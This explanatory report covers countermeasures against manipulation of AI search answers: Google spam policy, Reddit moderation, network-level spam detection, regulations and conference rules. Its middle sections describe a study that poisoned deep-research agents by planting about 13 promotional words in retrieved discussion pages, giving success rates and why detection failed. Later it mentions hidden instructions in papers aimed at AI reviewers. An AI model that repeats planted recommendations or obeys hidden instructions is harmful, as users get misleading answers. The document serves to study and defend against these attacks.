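Lily Ray, the search consultant who argued that self-promotional lists may help rivals, has measured one possible effect of Google's spam updates. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports her finding that citations of such lists in AI Overviews fell by 38%. In a set of 100 business software queries, 83% of the Google AI answers that cited a company's self-ranking list did not recommend that company. Ray works with companies that Google has penalized, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Without a comparison group, her finding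 also doesn't show that the spam updates caused the drop. The drop may not last, because in the study of product reviews described earlier, pages with affiliate links slowly returned after each change to Google's ranking system.

In October Google changed its advice to publishers several times. On October 1 it told them it is "critical" to check all AI-generated content by hand before publishing, including page titles and image descriptions. Later that month it updated its spam guidance for websites that host other people's content. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the new text, which covers tools that let users publish shared pages, generated content or web apps. Google advises these hosts to keep such pages out of search by default if users make them only to share by link. It also suggests alerts for sudden jumps in new pages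 and for a few users who create a large share of them.

This help guide does not introduce a new ban, because Google's policy already covered spam that users post on other people's sites. Search consultant Marie Haynes asked whether penalties for AI tools would follow, but Google had not announced any.

### Thirteen words on someone else's page

A host may struggle to follow that advice when the spam is a single comment in an honest discussion. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tests how much such a comment can influence deep-research agents, which are AI systems that split a question into many web searches and write a long report with sources. Someone posting a comment can't predict the searches, but the Cornell Tech researchers suspected that related questions would keep leading to the same few discussion pages.

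One study ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as canceling a Comcast subscription or finding Mexican food near Austin, through three open systems. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users post the content, mostly Reddit. For each system, at least ten of the 11 topics had at least one such page that came up for more than one question.

For each topic, the researchers then invented a product or business and wrote about 13 words promoting it. Their software intercepted the search results and added the words to the short preview of the page the agent had retrieved most often, so they posted nothing online. In a second version, they added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic.

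| | Agent received the 13 words | Report named the invented product or business | Report named it when the text was in full threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Co-STORM** | 60.6% | 30.7% | 18.8% |
| **STORM** | 76.2% | 37.1% | 30.7% |
| **OmniThink** | 57.4% | 21.7% | 18.3% |

The paper's summary gives higher figures, 38% to 51%, but these count only cases where the agent received the planted text. The full-thread results are probably a better guide to what a comment can do, because an author can't choose which words a search engine shows in its preview. Even in the full-thread results, the planted text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved.

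The test could overstate the danger. The researchers chose their target pages by watching the agents' own searches, which an outsider usually can't do. All three systems used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, and no moderator had a chance to delete the text. On the other hand, the researchers put the text at the end of each thread, where an agent is least likely to use it.

Whether STORM passed on a recommendation it received also depended on the topic. It always did so for a fictitious roadside assistance service and never for a fictitious cryptocurrency.

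### Who has to clean it up

An automatic filter for strange wording would have removed honest comments before the planted text, because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts. Comparing reports written with and without the planted text also failed, because the two versions were nearly the same.

A provider can ignore sites where anyone can post. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM, an AI grader's average score for its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still count this as a loss of quality, arguing that such grades barely reflect the loss of first-hand experience. Commercial providers seem to have made different choices about these sites. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of the 748 citations from OpenAI's Deep Research.

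If providers keep using these pages, much of the moderation falls to the sites that host them. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes sellers of peptides, which people take as supplements, flooding a Reddit community for "biohackers" with promotional posts. After an early version of the Cornell Tech paper appeared, moderators of a supplements community changed their practices in response to such attacks. The researchers then tested 460 supplement questions, and 10% of the reports named a nonexistent compound.

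Reddit's moderators, who are mostly volunteers, do the monitoring, but most of the benefit goes to AI companies and to people who may never visit Reddit. Economic models of shared resources predict too little monitoring in this situation.

Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit uses AI to find marketing aimed at chatbots. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026), Reddit's AI tools reduced users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly two million fake votes a day. The drop in exposure is a real outcome, but it measures what people see on Reddit, not what chatbots repeat. The number of votes removed could rise because Reddit is catching a larger share of fake votes or because spammers are casting more.

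### Judging networks instead of pages

Google's researchers have also worked on spam that looks harmless one item at a time. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten et al., 2026) describes a system in use at a major online video platform. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, one part of the system groups accounts that seem to share an operator or a script, and another looks for templates that recur in their content. If enough accounts in a group use the same template, the platform removes the whole group. Because the evidence includes how the accounts behave, a spammer can't avoid detection just by rewording every video.

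The marketing writer Balaji (2026) reports in *Google builds a machine to catch AI slop at scale* that 50,000 groups and 130,000 channels were removed during six months of the system's use. That is an average of 2.6 channels per group, so either most operations were small or the system found only parts of them. The count doesn't show how many of the removed channels were honest.

*The Synthetic Gap* (Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system, SAFE, in which one AI agent coordinates several others that investigate a suspicious group as a human analyst would. The team designed it because human investigators can't keep up with the volume. Some search marketers linked SAFE to the September spam update, but Rijo (2026), in *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks*, found no support for this in *The Synthetic Gap*, which never mentions web search and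 contains no test results.

The same approach could work on web pages. Researchers used similar clues to uncover the paid network in China. But honest sellers who hire the same agency or use the same AI writing tool may also look like a network, and a mistake would penalize all of them at once.

### Other AI providers

Microsoft has warned since at least 2025, in its guidelines for the search engine Bing, that hidden commands to its language models can get a site demoted or removed. This rule is narrower than Google's because it doesn't cover text that contains no command, such as a made-up laboratory test.

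OpenAI and Perplexity have made promises mainly about their own conduct. OpenAI tells publishers that they cannot secure a top place in ChatGPT's search results. When it announced advertising in January 2026, it promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Perplexity began selling sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 but did not let sponsors write or edit the answers. These promises limit what an author can buy from the provider, but an author can still pay a GEO firm to fill the web with articles.

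### Governments

American, European and Chinese authorities can already use rules on deceptive advertising, though the rules discussed here were not written for AI answers. Since October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission has banned fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, with penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation. The same rule bars companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. A "best cameras" list on a seller's own branded site may fall outside this ban because visitors can see whose site it is, but people who read only an AI summary of the list may not know whose site it came from.

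Since May 2022, search services in the European Union have had to disclose when a company has paid for a higher ranking. This rule clearly covers payments to the provider. It less clearly covers payments to a GEO firm, since the provider may not know about them.

European action has also limited one of Google's penalties. Google's site reputation policy targets well-known websites that host other companies' pages so that those pages rank higher than they would elsewhere. For example, a medical site might host a page advertising casinos. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether the policy unfairly demoted news publishers. *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google dropped these penalties in the European Economic Area (EEA) in August 2026 but kept them elsewhere. In the EEA, Google may instead rank the hosted section separately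 from the rest of the site, and site owners can take disputes to mediation. Researchers could estimate the penalties' effect by comparing results inside and outside the EEA.

China has required product reviews with a purchase link to be labeled as advertising since May 2023, and AI-generated content to be labeled as such since September 2025. An article that a GEO firm writes for an assistant needs no purchase link, so the first rule wouldn't cover it, and a label showing that AI wrote it wouldn't reveal who paid. The state broadcaster's program in March 2026 may have been the strongest official pressure on GEO firms so far, but it did not reduce the number of active accounts in the paid network.

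### Fees, caps and rejected papers

Conferences, funders and employers know who is submitting, so they can use measures that would be hard to apply on the open web. The AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 introduced a fee of $100 per paper. It waived the fee if none of the paper's authors had another submission, and planned to use the money to support reviewers. A fee like this deters papers with little chance of success. If acceptance is worth $5,000 to an author, a paper that costs nothing to write is worth submitting only if its chance of acceptance is at least 2%. But the fee would hardly discourage an author from polishing a paper for an AI reviewer, since it is the same either way.

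In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, announced that from that September each lead researcher could submit no more than six applications a year, and that it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. By the agency's own account, few researchers averaged more than six a year, so the cap stops extreme cases but probably does little about total volume, since many people could use AI to go from one application to three and stay within the limit.

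Some conferences also punish attempts to steer AI reviewers. In August 2025 ICLR announced that it would treat a hidden instruction that produces a favorable review as collusion between author and reviewer, and that it could reject the paper. ICML 2026 hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The instructions were meant to make a model insert particular phrases into its review, and the organizers rejected 497 papers (about 2% of submissions) belonging to reviewers they caught. This shows that a conference can enforce a rule when offenders have their own papers at stake, but reviewers' answers in the ICML survey described earlier suggest that many were not caught.

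Employers have moved toward evidence that is harder to produce with a model. Employers on Freelancer.com, as described earlier, turned to work histories. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one round of in-person interviews. An interview works like an application fee because it takes the applicant's time, but it also takes the employer's.

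The measures differ in how they are supposed to work, and most have no published measure of success:

| How it works | Examples | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Google's spam updates, Reddit's filters, removal of video networks | Fewer citations of self-ranking lists, less spam on Reddit, 130,000 channels removed |
| **Price** | Conference fees, in-person interviews | Announced, effect unknown |
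| **Quantity** | Six grant applications a year | Announced, effect unknown |
| **Liability** | US fines for fake reviews, rejection of papers | 497 papers rejected |
| **Disclosure** | Labels on advertising and AI-generated content | In force, effect on AI answers unknown |

The detection figures measure how much spam a gatekeeper removed or stopped citing, so a provider would also need to check whether its answers became more accurate.

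### Do strict rules favor established names?

Strict rules may be harder on small companies than on large ones. Corbeels (2026) warns in *Google AI Spam Policy* that small companies now have to worry about whether their content is trusted enough to appear in AI answers, as well as where it ranks. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, which helps a large publisher with a long record more than a new shop. Checking every AI-written sentence by hand is also easier for a company with editors. If providers respond to planted comments by ignoring forums, unknown sellers lose one of the few places where satisfied customers can vouch for them.

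Some rules burden established sites and authors more than newcomers. The site reputation policy stops famous sites from letting other companies benefit from their rank, and the conference fee exempts authors who submit only one paper. An established site also has more to lose from a penalty than a new one. Weak enforcement doesn't necessarily help newcomers. In the skincare experiment, the famous brand won back nearly all its recommendations once every unknown brand used the same trick.

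The answer probably depends on how often Google penalizes honest small sites by mistake and how quickly those sites recover. Google could settle much of this by publishing its penalties and successful appeals by site size.
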